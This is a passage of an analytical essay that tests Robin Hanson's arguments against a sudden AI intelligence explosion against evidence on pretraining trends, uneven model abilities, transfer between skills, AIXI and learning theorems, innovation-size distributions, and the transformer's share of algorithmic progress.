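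A sudden improvement like this in one company's pretraining could come from a discovery about intelligence, but gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem in early 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from around March, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then, OpenAI also had much more computing power than its earlier pretraining had used, so it could scale up quickly several times in a row. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation.

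Anthropic's curve fits this explanation fairly well. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was relatively flat. We'd expect this pattern if part of OpenAI's jump was catching up. However, the companies used different text, so nobody can compare their losses directly. gw's explanation also doesn't rule out an important new idea during those two years of research.

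Part of the jump could also be an artefact. OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from the measurement, though Don't Worry About the Vase expresses doubt about this. Differences in how models divide text into tokens could also affect the results. If one model's tokens are twice as long as another's, its loss per token will be about twice as high even if it predicts the text equally well, because it makes half as many predictions and each is harder. OpenAI changed how it divides text with GPT-4o, and it's unclear whether the published losses correct for that.

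General ability doesn't seem to have started improving faster when the loss did. METR found no break at that point in Epoch's index or in its own. The score of OpenAI's main model also stayed close to the trend since 2024, rising from 153 in December 2025 to 161 in July 2026, or about 13 points a year. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, and that this skill can raise benchmark scores when the loss hardly changes. If they're right, OpenAI's earlier gains came more from that skill and its recent gains more from pretraining, so the total rose steadily. They present this as a hypothesis, in a note that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

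This matters for a sudden intelligence explosion because the largest recent jump in the most basic measure of AI progress didn't show up as a jump in general ability. That may change. Epoch's list stops in August, before GPT-6.2 Astra. Pachocki also thinks a rapid series of advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

### Very good here, poor there

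Today's models have uneven abilities, which average scores obscure. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They based their tests on a standard theory of human intelligence that puts g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge below it, and narrow skills at the bottom. They gave ten broad abilities equal weight. GPT-4 scored 27 percent overall and GPT-5 a little under 60 percent, but both scored zero for storing new long-term memories, a deficit that would be a severe neurological impairment in a person.

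That zero looks like a missing module. A language model's internal numbers normally stay fixed after training, so it can't learn from a conversation unless its developers add a separate system for that. More pretraining would make the model better at many things but probably wouldn't add this ability.

The results from late 2026 are even more uneven. ARC-AGI-3, the latest of Chollet's benchmarks, puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments where it must work out what to do. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve all of the environments, and the best models scored under 1 percent. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent. That month, Sarah Wang reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that the same model did worse than chance at choosing the better of two AI safety research proposals. TASTE contains 92 such pairs and uses experts' judgments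 as the answer key. The best model in August had agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, and TASTE's designers estimated that human judges would agree with them 77 percent of the time.

Astra scored 100 percent on the puzzles when the software that manages how it takes in a task and acts on it was adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard software it scored 70.3 percent, so about 30 points depended on the software. On TASTE, someone who guessed on all 92 pairs would often score 5 points above or below 50 percent, so a score slightly below chance doesn't mean that Astra tends to prefer the worse proposal. Experts can also be wrong about which proposal is better. But Astra's results show that a model can excel at unfamiliar puzzles and still lack a kind of judgment that human researchers have to some degree.

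This gap matters for the argument about an intelligence explosion because a system that improves itself has to choose which research ideas to pursue. Reinforcement learning needs grades, so it works best on abilities that are easy to grade. Research judgment may improve more slowly than mathematics because a computer can check a proof in seconds, while a research proposal may take months to test.

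But uneven skills alone don't rule out a common mechanism. A single learning method will produce uneven skills if it is trained on a million graded problems in algebra and only a few hundred in research judgment. People learn law and tennis with the same brain and end up much better at whichever they practised more.

### Whether one skill helps another

Training experiments are more useful here because they can keep everything else nearly the same. In *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), Aryabumi and colleagues pretrained models with and without computer code. Compared with training only on text, adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2 percent and knowledge of the world by up to 4.2 percent, but it improved performance on code about twelvefold.

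Huan and colleagues tested more than twenty models with special training in reasoning for *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). Most of the models that did well at mathematics failed to carry the gains over to other fields. In a controlled experiment, the researchers then trained the same starting model on mathematics alone, using two different methods. Reinforcement learning improved the model in other fields too, while training it to imitate worked solutions often made it worse at things it could already do.

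The mathematics was the same in both cases, so whether a skill transfers depends partly on how the model learns it. That is encouraging for anyone seeking better general methods of learning. It also fits the trend in Epoch's broad index, where scores started to rise more than twice as fast when companies began using reinforcement learning on a large scale, mostly on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers.

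Epoch AI checked whether progress on four measures sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. It found no acceleration on one of them, which is based on a benchmark called WeirdML. In WeirdML, models have five attempts to submit working code for unusual machine-learning problems, without outside tools. Epoch suggests that reinforcement learning hadn't concentrated on that kind of setting. If so, even other coding tasks can be too different from the training tasks to benefit much.

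The timing also suggests that the gains come from a method that each company had to learn to use. In a recent entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that each company's pace of improvement on Epoch's index roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. He suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both speedups and that Anthropic adopted it later. Others attribute Anthropic's speedup to AI's help with the research. If nostalgebraist is right, one broadly useful method roughly doubled the pace of general progress at one company, and a competitor caught up after about a year.

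Premise 3 of Hanson's argument, that it is very hard to raise many abilities at once, is therefore wrong about language models. Pretraining does this routinely, and reinforcement learning does it to some extent. A single dimension accounts for between half and nine-tenths of the variation in models' scores, though Kearns's results suggest that much of this is the effect of model size. But wherever someone has changed the training and measured the result, a large part of the effect has been specific to particular skills, as with the twelvefold gain in coding and the 8 percent gain in reasoning. The learning procedure seems to be mostly shared across skills, but the skills still depend heavily on what each model practises. A discovery that improved the procedure could raise most abilities together, but its owner would still need data and practice tasks for each ability, and a way to grade abilities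 like research judgment.

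## What mathematics says about a general theory of learning

Hanson wants clearer signs that a powerful theory of intelligence exists. In one sense, researchers have had such a theory for decades. It fits on one line and describes an agent that can attempt any task a computer could simulate. No other agent can get a higher average score over those tasks, if simpler tasks count for more. Publishing the theory didn't set off an explosion, because no computer can run it. Other theorems limit what learning programs can do, but people often claim that they prove more than they do.

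### Simplicity as the length of a program

The theory measures how simple a bit string x is by its Kolmogorov complexity K(x), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A record of a trillion coin flips almost certainly has high complexity, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings.

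K(x) depends on the programming language. A program written for one language will run in another if you add an interpreter, so switching languages changes the complexity of any string by at most the length of the interpreter. This difference is negligible for very long strings but can matter for short ones.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, used program length to define an ideal predictor, now called Solomonoff induction. It considers every program that might be producing the data. A program of length ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves its weight. The predictor discards programs whose output contradicts the data so far, then averages the predictions of the rest according to their weights.

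*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, which most people continue with 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then gives 58 for k = 5. If the obvious rule takes 20 bits to write as a program and the long formula takes 40, the obvious rule gets about a million times as much weight.

Solomonoff's predictor learns very fast. Suppose we score each prediction as in pretraining, with a loss measured in bits, so a 50 percent guess has a loss of one bit. If a 1,000-bit program generates the data, a bound in Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, implies that the predictor's total loss is at most about 1,000 bits, however long the sequence. Someone who always guessed 50 percent would reach a loss of 1,000 bits after 1,000 steps.

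### A formula for intelligence

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's predictor, which only makes predictions, to AIXI, an agent that chooses actions and receives observations and rewards. At each step, AIXI considers every program that could be its environment and is consistent with its history, again giving shorter programs more weight. It then calculates how much reward to expect from each action, assuming it chooses as well as possible afterwards, and takes the best one. AIXI will also experiment when it expects the knowledge to bring more reward later than it gives up now.

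Hutter and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, used the same idea to measure intelligence. They define the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score. Each μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess, together with the rewards available in it. The sum runs over all computable environments in which the total reward can't exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe therefore has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

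Deep Blue scores very badly on this measure because chess takes many bits to describe and Deep Blue can't do anything else. It scores lower than a crude agent Legg and Hutter describe, which keeps a table of which actions led to rewards, takes the best-looking action 90 percent of the time and acts at random otherwise. AIXI has the highest possible score.

Υ is a weighted total over many tasks, so it resembles the definition of intelligence that Hanson gave in 2014. But the agent with the highest total has one rule for learning and one for choosing actions, rather than thousands of modules. So defining intelligence as average performance doesn't imply the bundle view, and if computation were unlimited, the bundle view would be wrong about the best possible agent.

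Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the data is preferable, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. The choice of programming language can also matter more than the argument about interpreters implies. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), some choices of starting weights prevent AIXI from ever learning to act optimally. For example, an agent that starts out almost certain that trying anything new will be disastrous may never find out that it is wrong. Making the agent explore more can help.

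### Why the theory gave nobody sudden power

AIXI is uncomputable. Calculating its weights exactly would require knowing which programs eventually produce the right output and which run forever without producing it. Turing proved that no program can determine this in every case.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes a version called AIXItl that a computer could run in principle. It uses only programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per decision. It first searches for proofs that particular programs never overestimate the reward they will get. Then, at each decision, it runs every program with such a proof and follows the one that predicts the most reward. By Hutter's criterion, AIXItl is at least as intelligent as any of these programs. But each decision takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. If l is 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, 2^l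 has 302 digits. The initial search for proofs typically takes even longer.

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), by Veness, Ng and colleagues, describes an agent that needs far less computation than AIXI but gives up most of its generality. The agent looks only for patterns in its recent history and samples possible futures instead of examining them all. It learned several small games without knowing the rules, which was a real achievement for one general method, but it learned slowly. It needed 500,000 rounds of experience and about four seconds of search per move to play tic-tac-toe almost optimally against an opponent who moved at random, while a child can learn the game in a few minutes. A simplified poker game with three cards took 5 million rounds. In a version of Pac-Man that hid most of the maze, the agent learned to look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase them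 after eating a power pill.

Hutter acknowledged the problem, writing that he had reduced AI to "(mere) computational questions" that were still highly complicated. In theory, he disagreed with the common belief that intelligence can't fit into a few formulas and takes many methods and a lot of explicit knowledge, because AIXI is simple and seems to do everything required. He partly agreed in practice, since special-purpose algorithms would reduce the computation needed. Hanson could therefore be right about the machines people can build even if he is wrong about intelligence in principle.

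Legg and Hutter also co-wrote a Google DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which acknowledges that this theory arguably isn't the main driver of modern AI. The report compares the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately give engineers a way to build a modern combustion engine. Hanson made much the same point to Hanania using steam engines.

The theory also explains little about self-improvement. AIXI is already at the top of the scale, so it can't become more intelligent. It considers only computable environments, and because AIXI is uncomputable, none of them can contain it. It therefore can't reason about being part of the world, which a machine planning to rebuild itself would need to do. Genewein and colleagues point to a recent extension that addresses this problem.

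They also say that pretraining a large language model to predict text can count as approximating Solomonoff induction with limited resources, and that the approximation improves with scale. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects this comparison, and Ebtekar and colleagues describe the evidence for it as preliminary. If the comparison is right, AI companies have been approaching the ideal for years, mostly without using the theory, and without any single company outpacing the rest of the world.

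### The no-free-lunch theorem

Another well-known theorem seems to imply that general learning is impossible. Suppose there are three inputs, A, B and C, each labeled yes or no. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to guess the label of C.

There are eight ways to label A, B and C, and they form four pairs. Within a pair, A and B have the same labels, but C is yes in one case and no in the other. The learner is given only the labels of A and B, so it makes the same guess about C in both cases and is right in exactly one. Averaged over all eight labellings, every learner is therefore right half the time, whether it always guesses yes, copies the label of B or uses an algorithm nobody has invented yet.

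More data doesn't help, because even after a learner has seen the labels for 999 of 1,000 inputs, the last one could still have either label.

Experience with earlier problems doesn't help either. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population of creatures, each born with a fixed response to each of 19 possible inputs. Each day brings one input, and every creature that responds wrongly dies. If all possible sets of responses are equally common at the start, the survivors of the first three days do no better than chance on a new input on the fourth, because their three correct responses are unrelated to how they respond to anything else. So evolution can't explain successful learning unless some sets of responses were more common than others at the start.

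Some researchers use the theorem to argue against general intelligence. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) correctly concludes that any claim of general learning assumes some particular range of tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues go further, citing the theorem to support their view that generality is intractable and, in practice, a myth. But the theorem applies equally to specialists. A program designed only for protein folding is also right half the time on average over all possible labellings. If the theorem showed that general learners can't work, it would also show that specialists can't work and that people can't learn. Goldfeder and colleagues have a better argument for specialization, which is that training on one task can interfere with another.

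### Real data have patterns

The theorem's average counts every labelling equally, and the vast majority of labellings have no pattern. Legg and Hutter's measure gives more weight to simpler environments, and they pointed to this in reply to a critic who thought the theorem made universal intelligence impossible. The theorem therefore matters in practice only if real problems resemble random draws from all possible problems.

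Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real-world data are not random. Random data almost never compress. At most one string in 2^99, or about 6 × 10^29, has a description at least 100 bits shorter than the string itself. The researchers trained neural networks on tables of data and collections of images, then used each network to encode the correct labels in fewer bits. Most of the labels compressed well even when the researchers counted the bits needed to store the network, which would be practically impossible for random labels.

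The researchers then tested whether a learner designed for one kind of data could handle another. They took tables on subjects such as advertisement clicks and airline delays, and turned each row into a small picture with one pixel for each column. They gave these pictures to a type of network designed for photographs. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually related, but in these pictures their positions meant nothing. The networks performed well anyway, and a preference for simple rules could explain almost all of their success.

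Language models are also biased towards simplicity. GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that required longer formulas, and this bias was stronger in its larger versions. Even untrained models with random parameters tended to produce simple sequences.

Goldblum and colleagues also combined a small image network, which did well on small datasets, with a large one that did better on a big dataset. By penalising reliance on the large network, they got a single learner that worked well in both cases. They calculate that even choosing between specialist models needs little data. If a program tested 100 million models on 20,000 examples and picked the best, that model's accuracy on new data would almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its test result.

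This is a convincing answer to the no-free-lunch objection. Researchers mostly collect data in which they expect to find patterns, so their datasets aren't a fair sample of all problems, but a machine trying to outdo people would also work on problems with patterns.

The same findings are weaker evidence that a great discovery is still to come. Ordinary neural networks already prefer simplicity, so no project can gain a secret lead by discovering that preference. Better designs do seem possible, though. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, do only a limited amount of computation on each input, so they can't carry out some simple procedures that would work on many problems. They have also failed at some easy tasks with a recursive structure. A design without this limit might improve many abilities at once.

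### Is there an elegant theory that a computer can run?

AIXI is elegant but uncomputable. Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) proves that, at least in a strong sense, no computable theory is nearly as simple and general. Legg considers programs that read a sequence of bits and predict the next one, with unlimited time, memory and data. A program learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

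For any predictor p, we can write a program that generates a sequence by repeatedly running p on the bits so far and outputting the opposite of its prediction. The predictor will be wrong about every bit. The program is only p plus a few instructions, so every predictor fails on some sequence that is hardly more complex than the predictor itself.

A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of about n or more. For example, a 10,000-bit program can't learn all the sequences that 20,000-bit programs can produce. Legg also shows that a predictor with a complexity only slightly above n is enough.

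A second theorem shows that if a system of axioms is consistent, then for large enough n it cannot prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n. If such a proof existed, a short program could go through all possible proofs in order until it found one, then print the predictor that the proof was about. The program would consist of some fixed instructions and the number n, which takes only about 20 bits to write if n is a million. It would therefore be a very short description of the predictor, which the first theorem rules out. Legg estimates that the limit is on the order of 1,000 bits. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly a matter of experiment.

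This result rules out a theory of prediction that is short, computable and powerful in Legg's sense. It supports Hanson less strongly than it appears to, because a predictor that is powerful in this sense must learn every sequence up to a given complexity, including sequences designed to defeat it.

Legg shows that one small, fixed predictor can learn every sequence whose nth bit, from some point onwards, takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. The difficult cases are the remaining sequences, which keep exceeding that limit. For the 300th bit, the limit is already about 2 × 10^90 steps. No real computer could get far in producing such a sequence, so learning about the world seems unlikely to require predicting one.

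The small predictor is also impractical. By the 50th bit, it may need about 5 × 10^30 steps, because it runs every program of up to 50 bits for a very long time. Legg also points out that a version of his first theorem holds when complexity includes running time, since reversing a bit adds almost nothing to that complexity. A predictor that is very powerful in his sense must therefore be long, slow or both.

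### A short program with a lot of data

In Legg's theorem, a predictor includes everything it has stored, so for a language model the predictor is the trained model with all its internal numbers, not just the code that trained it. If the code is a million bits long and the training text contains trillions, the trained model can be far more complex than the code because it has absorbed some of the text's complexity. Goldblum and colleagues mention a nearly state-of-the-art image network that can be defined in 280 characters of code. Legg's theorem therefore doesn't conflict with Chollet's suggestion that AGI might fit in 10,000 lines of code plus a large base of knowledge.

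Sometimes a short program can produce a strong learner without outside data. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. A program containing the rules of Go, the training code and a short recipe for generating random-looking numbers could, in principle, produce an equally strong player. Because a short program can generate it, such a player is simple in Kolmogorov's sense, however many parameters it has. It plays Go far better than any person, though it would fail to predict many sequences no more complex than itself.

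A theorem by Ebtekar and colleagues is more useful for judging what a machine could learn on its own. They give Solomonoff's predictor access to everything an observer already knows or can look up. Another predictor can do substantially better only if its code contains further information about the data, and no short program can create that information from nothing. For example, given unlimited computation, people could in principle have derived much of today's AI code from what they knew in 1960, but not the images from telescopes built later.

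An isolated machine might therefore discover much better algorithms just by thinking, but it couldn't deduce the result of a clinical trial if nothing it knew determined the answer. It also couldn't deduce Hanson's local facts, which it would have to look up or collect. Looking facts up can be quick, so needing them slows a foom less than if every fact required a new experiment.

These theorems rule out a learner that beats chance when averaged over every possible labelling, and a computable predictor that learns all sequences up to a complexity far above its own. But they leave open whether a short program could learn about the actual world much more efficiently than today's systems. That depends mostly on how much computation this would take, and experts' assumptions about such requirements can be wrong, as AI systems showed in October 2026 with a surprisingly fast algorithm for the logic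 problem 3-SAT. The theorems also leave open whether the remaining gains in efficiency would come from one great discovery or from hundreds of small ones.

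## How often one discovery improves many abilities

Past inventions are better evidence than theorems about whether a great discovery about learning is still to come. Hanson's fourth premise, that very general and very useful theories are rare, is a claim about history. Testing it takes more than counting broad discoveries, because a few of them could account for most of the progress.

### Hanson's case for small steps

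In *Irreducible Detail*, a 2014 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson lists five fields whose best theories also imply limits on any future theory. Thermodynamics predicts the broad behaviour of a physical system but implies that learning its exact state takes a lot of resources. Finance theory describes the overall spread of returns but implies that few people can predict particular returns, since anyone who could do so cheaply would make a fortune. In code-breaking, he doubts there could be a general way to break all codes, because there are so many possible codes and so many ways to find weaknesses in them. His other two examples are ecosystems and innovation itself.

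Hanson then adds intelligence to the list. He writes that general theories can tell us what intelligence means, but that the key to being smart is "having many not-fully-general tools". In a competitive software market, most ways of finding or improving another tool cost more than they earn. If most of the value lies in many expensive tools, there may be no powerful general theory left for one project to find. Hanson calls this the main reason he is sceptical about a sudden intelligence explosion, or "foom".

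A reader pointed out that the list mixes two kinds of limit. Nobody can get around the laws of thermodynamics, but markets stay unpredictable because traders respond to any theory that works. Neither limit obviously applies to intelligence. For example, a protein doesn't fold differently because somebody learned to predict its shape. Hanson's examples show that the world is full of detail no theory will supply, but a better method of learning could still help a machine pick up that detail faster.

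Hanson held much the same view in 2008, in a post called "A.I. Old-Timers" reproduced in *Our Future*. He wrote that AI veterans think the field mostly needs many small innovations, and people who look for big ones mostly find the same old ideas. He quoted the AI pioneer Roger Schank, who expected special-purpose machines, such as one with information on every past shipping accident and another with expertise in sales. That forecast now looks wrong, because companies sell the same language model to shippers and sales teams.

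Hanson does recognise three known jumps that were very broad. In a 2013 post in the same collection, he says broadly capable systems suddenly and permanently began to grow faster with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He attributes all three jumps to better ways of sharing innovations. For example, farming spread along trade routes that carried seeds and animals, and industry grew out of networks of specialists who told one another which trials had worked. If he's right, these jumps helped people accumulate many small improvements, and they depended on openness, which a team would give up by keeping its theory secret.

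### How much the largest innovations are worth

Economic data mostly support Hanson. *Marginal gains matter but gamechangers transform* (Harford, 2017) describes a study in which the economists Daniel Garcia-Macia, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found that most American productivity growth came from existing companies improving existing products. Even the electric motor was of little use until manufacturers reworked production lines, redesigned factories and retrained workers.

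But such figures separate big ideas from small ones less neatly than they seem to. When a bottle factory replaces its steam engine with electric motors, an existing company is making an existing product more cheaply, so the accounts may record one great invention as thousands of small improvements.

Data on the sizes of individual innovations are harder to find. *One process*, a post on the Progress Forum, ranks productivity improvements in making glass containers, using figures that Anderson and Tushman published in 1990. No clear gap separates the big improvements from the small ones. Their sizes seem to roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the second largest is half the size of the largest, the third is a third, and so on. If 100 improvements followed that law exactly, the largest would account for 19 percent of the total and the top ten for 56 percent.

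Zipf's law is closely related to the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an innovation is more than x times the minimum size is x^(−α). A smaller α means more very large innovations. If α is above 1, the largest innovations, making up a fraction p of the total number, account for p^(1 − 1/α) of all the value.

| Exponent α | Held by the top 1% | Held by the top 1 in 10,000 | Held by the top 1 in a million |
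|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 5% | 1% |
| 1.2 | 46% | 22% | 10% |

Small innovations vastly outnumber large ones in every row. If the exponent is 2, the small ones also account for most of the value, as Hanson says. If it is 1.2, a research field could look much the same from day to day, but nearly half of its progress would come from the largest 1% of innovations.

Hanson usually claims that progress in AI is about as lumpy as progress in other fields. That may be true, but if the sizes of innovations in other fields are heavy-tailed, AI would still have an enormous innovation now and then.

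A large improvement can still be narrow. A new furnace could transform glassmaking without helping any other industry, so these distributions are only indirect evidence about a theory that would raise most mental abilities.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, looks for sudden jumps instead. It extrapolates the past trend on some measure and, when an advance lands well above that trend, counts how many years of progress at the old rate the jump equals. If a speed record had been rising by 2 miles an hour each year and a new engine raised it by 60, the jump would equal 30 years of progress. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts says that large jumps are extremely rare across all technologies and finds no convincing argument that AI will be an exception, though it considers the question open.

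Results can also jump without a jump in understanding. A reader of Hanson's blog gave the example of the first nuclear bomb. The largest nuclear explosion people could produce stayed at zero through many small improvements, then rose to about 22 kilotons once those improvements together produced a working bomb.

### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky thought he had seen a single advance that brought a large gain in 2017, when AlphaGo Zero mastered Go without human games. He took this as strong evidence against Hanson's view that AI has to duplicate the accumulated work of human civilisation, and wrote that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM".

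Hanson replied in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?*, a post from March 2018, that one big gain in AI shouldn't much change your estimate of how AI progress is distributed, just as one big earthquake shouldn't much change your estimate for earthquakes. Two big gains in a row would be stronger evidence.

The comparison works for earthquakes because seismologists have recorded so many of them. With less data, one large event can be strong evidence about the tail. Suppose a field has produced 1,000 innovations and one of them is at least 100 times the minimum size. The chance of seeing at least one that large is about 10 percent if α is 2 and about 98 percent if α is 1.2. Someone who initially thought the two exponents equally likely should now favour the heavier tail by about ten to one. Hanson could answer that he already had a strong opinion, based on the large literature on innovation,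 but the dispute was about whether AI follows the same pattern.

AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence that one discovery can improve many abilities. It became superhuman at only one game. Its successor, AlphaZero, used much the same method to master chess and shogi as well, but all three games have exact rules, and a program can play many practice games quickly. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson replied that such systems were still narrow and that things would change once they became general. Yudkowsky asked what evidence, "short of the world actually ending", would change Hanson's mind.

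Hanson used citations to test whether AI progress comes in unusually large steps. In most disciplines, citations follow the same distribution once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. If AI progress came in larger steps, he reasoned, a few AI papers should collect an unusually large share of the citations. He expected to find no unusual concentration in machine learning.

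I don't think anyone should lean on this test.

 

Hanson noted that his argument could fail if citations depend only on a paper's rank within its field. The top paper would then collect about the same share of citations whether it was slightly better than the runner-up or a thousand times better. He thought that would be surprising, but it seems at least partly true, because a later paper can cite an important one only once, however much it owes to the earlier work. Readers of the post also objected that a self-improving system might start from a small advance that snowballs, and that such an advance wouldn't stand out in the citations beforehand.

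### The transformer

Hanson wrote in *I Still Don't Get Foom* that in nine years as an AI researcher, ending around 1994, he had never seen the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference. He found that getting lots of detail right mattered far more. His post predates the transformer architecture, which researchers at Google published three years later.

Before the transformer, the usual network for language was the LSTM, which reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. A transformer lets each token draw directly on other tokens, however far back they are, through a mechanism called attention. In training, it can also process all the tokens of a passage at once, which suits modern chips. The same design now underlies models that translate, write programs and prove theorems.

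According to *Maybe a slight tweak to the LLM architecture*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the transformer paper combined several ideas rather than presenting a single insight, and attention had already been important in machine translation three years earlier.

Estimates of how much the transformer contributed differ widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the transformer let developers reach the same performance with about a seventh of the computing power. On a logarithmic scale, where two doublings count twice as much as one, that was about 20 percent of the algorithmic gains over nine years, or nearly two years of progress.

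Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments instead of relying on published results. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its newer components with older ones, and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same loss. Most components changed this amount by less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped. Their separate effects multiplied to a 21.7-fold gain over an LSTM, but the measured combined gain was 7.9-fold.

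They then trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes and found that the gap widened with scale. At an easy target the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power, and at a harder one it needed 29 times as much. Extending those curves to the scale of 2023 gives this division of the gains:

| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 times | 72% |
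| A better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

Two changes account for 88 percent of the total. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has been less steady than smooth trends suggest, with long periods of small refinements between rare changes of architecture. This is much closer to Yudkowsky's view than to Hanson's.

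The estimate of the transformer's share depends on a large extrapolation, though. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* stresses that the experiments stop at about 1/100,000 of the scale they are supposed to explain. They also leave out most improvements in data, which Epoch thinks contributed a large part of the gains. Patel and Han found that data had contributed more than methods in small models, but they add that better methods may have mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which their experiment couldn't measure.

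If the gap does widen with scale, Hanson may have described his own experience accurately. Computers in the early 1990s were so slow that even the best architecture might have shown little advantage over its rivals. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for a model trained with 10^16 operations, all the inventions together were worth only about a 20-fold increase in computing power, less than the 32-fold increase that a decade of Moore's law would give. They warn that a great idea can look modest in a small experiment, and that some ideas might even make small models worse. A small team could therefore make such a discovery without recognizing its importance.

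### More computing power

Developers got most of the transformer's benefit by scaling it up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows about 5 times a year. In 2020 researchers published rules for dividing computing power between larger models and more data, and in 2022 others showed that the rules gave too little to data. Correcting this mistake (second row of the table) raised performance generally, because it improved the whole training run rather than any one skill.

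Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that researchers keep building human expertise into their programs, and that methods that use more computation keep beating those programs, according to Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026*. In chess, for instance, massive search on special hardware defeated programs full of human chess knowledge.

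The bitter lesson is evidence against using the bundle view to build AI, since hand-made modules for separate tasks kept losing to a few general methods. It doesn't favour a small team with a secret theory either, because the general methods won by using more computing power. Hanson had made a similar observation in 2014, writing that good software ideas usually have to wait until hardware is cheap enough to support them.

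*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that advances in the best models come mainly from more training computation. Technical progress matters most for less capable models, where the computation needed to reach modest abilities fell by factors of up to 8,000.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a deliberately extreme model to show what this could mean for an intelligence explosion. In the model, capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computation. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect. A machine that kept discovering better algorithms would therefore stop becoming more capable until it had more chips. The real limit is probably less strict, because some improvements help at any scale.

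### Reasoning models

The next broad change was a method of training. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, trained with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* found that an ordinary model would have needed roughly 10 times as much pretraining to do as well on tests of science and mathematics, though the estimates range from 1 to 100 times. But the extra training probably took less than 20 percent more computing power. Some of the gain comes from letting the model think for longer each time someone uses it, which also costs money.

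Epoch found improvement in most of the abilities it could check. About 10 percent of the benchmarks showed essentially no gain, and scores rose by more than 5 percentage points on most of the others. Mathematics and coding improved most. OpenAI reportedly found little improvement in personal writing, and the models barely improved at guessing where a photograph was taken. Benchmarks tend to have clear right answers, which this training rewards, so these figures may overstate how broad the benefit is.

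The gains came over months and years. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* finds that since April 2024 the best models have improved nearly twice as fast on its index as before, with no sudden jump at the start. Competitors also learned the method quickly, and the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to catch up with o1 within months.

### One general system or many narrow ones

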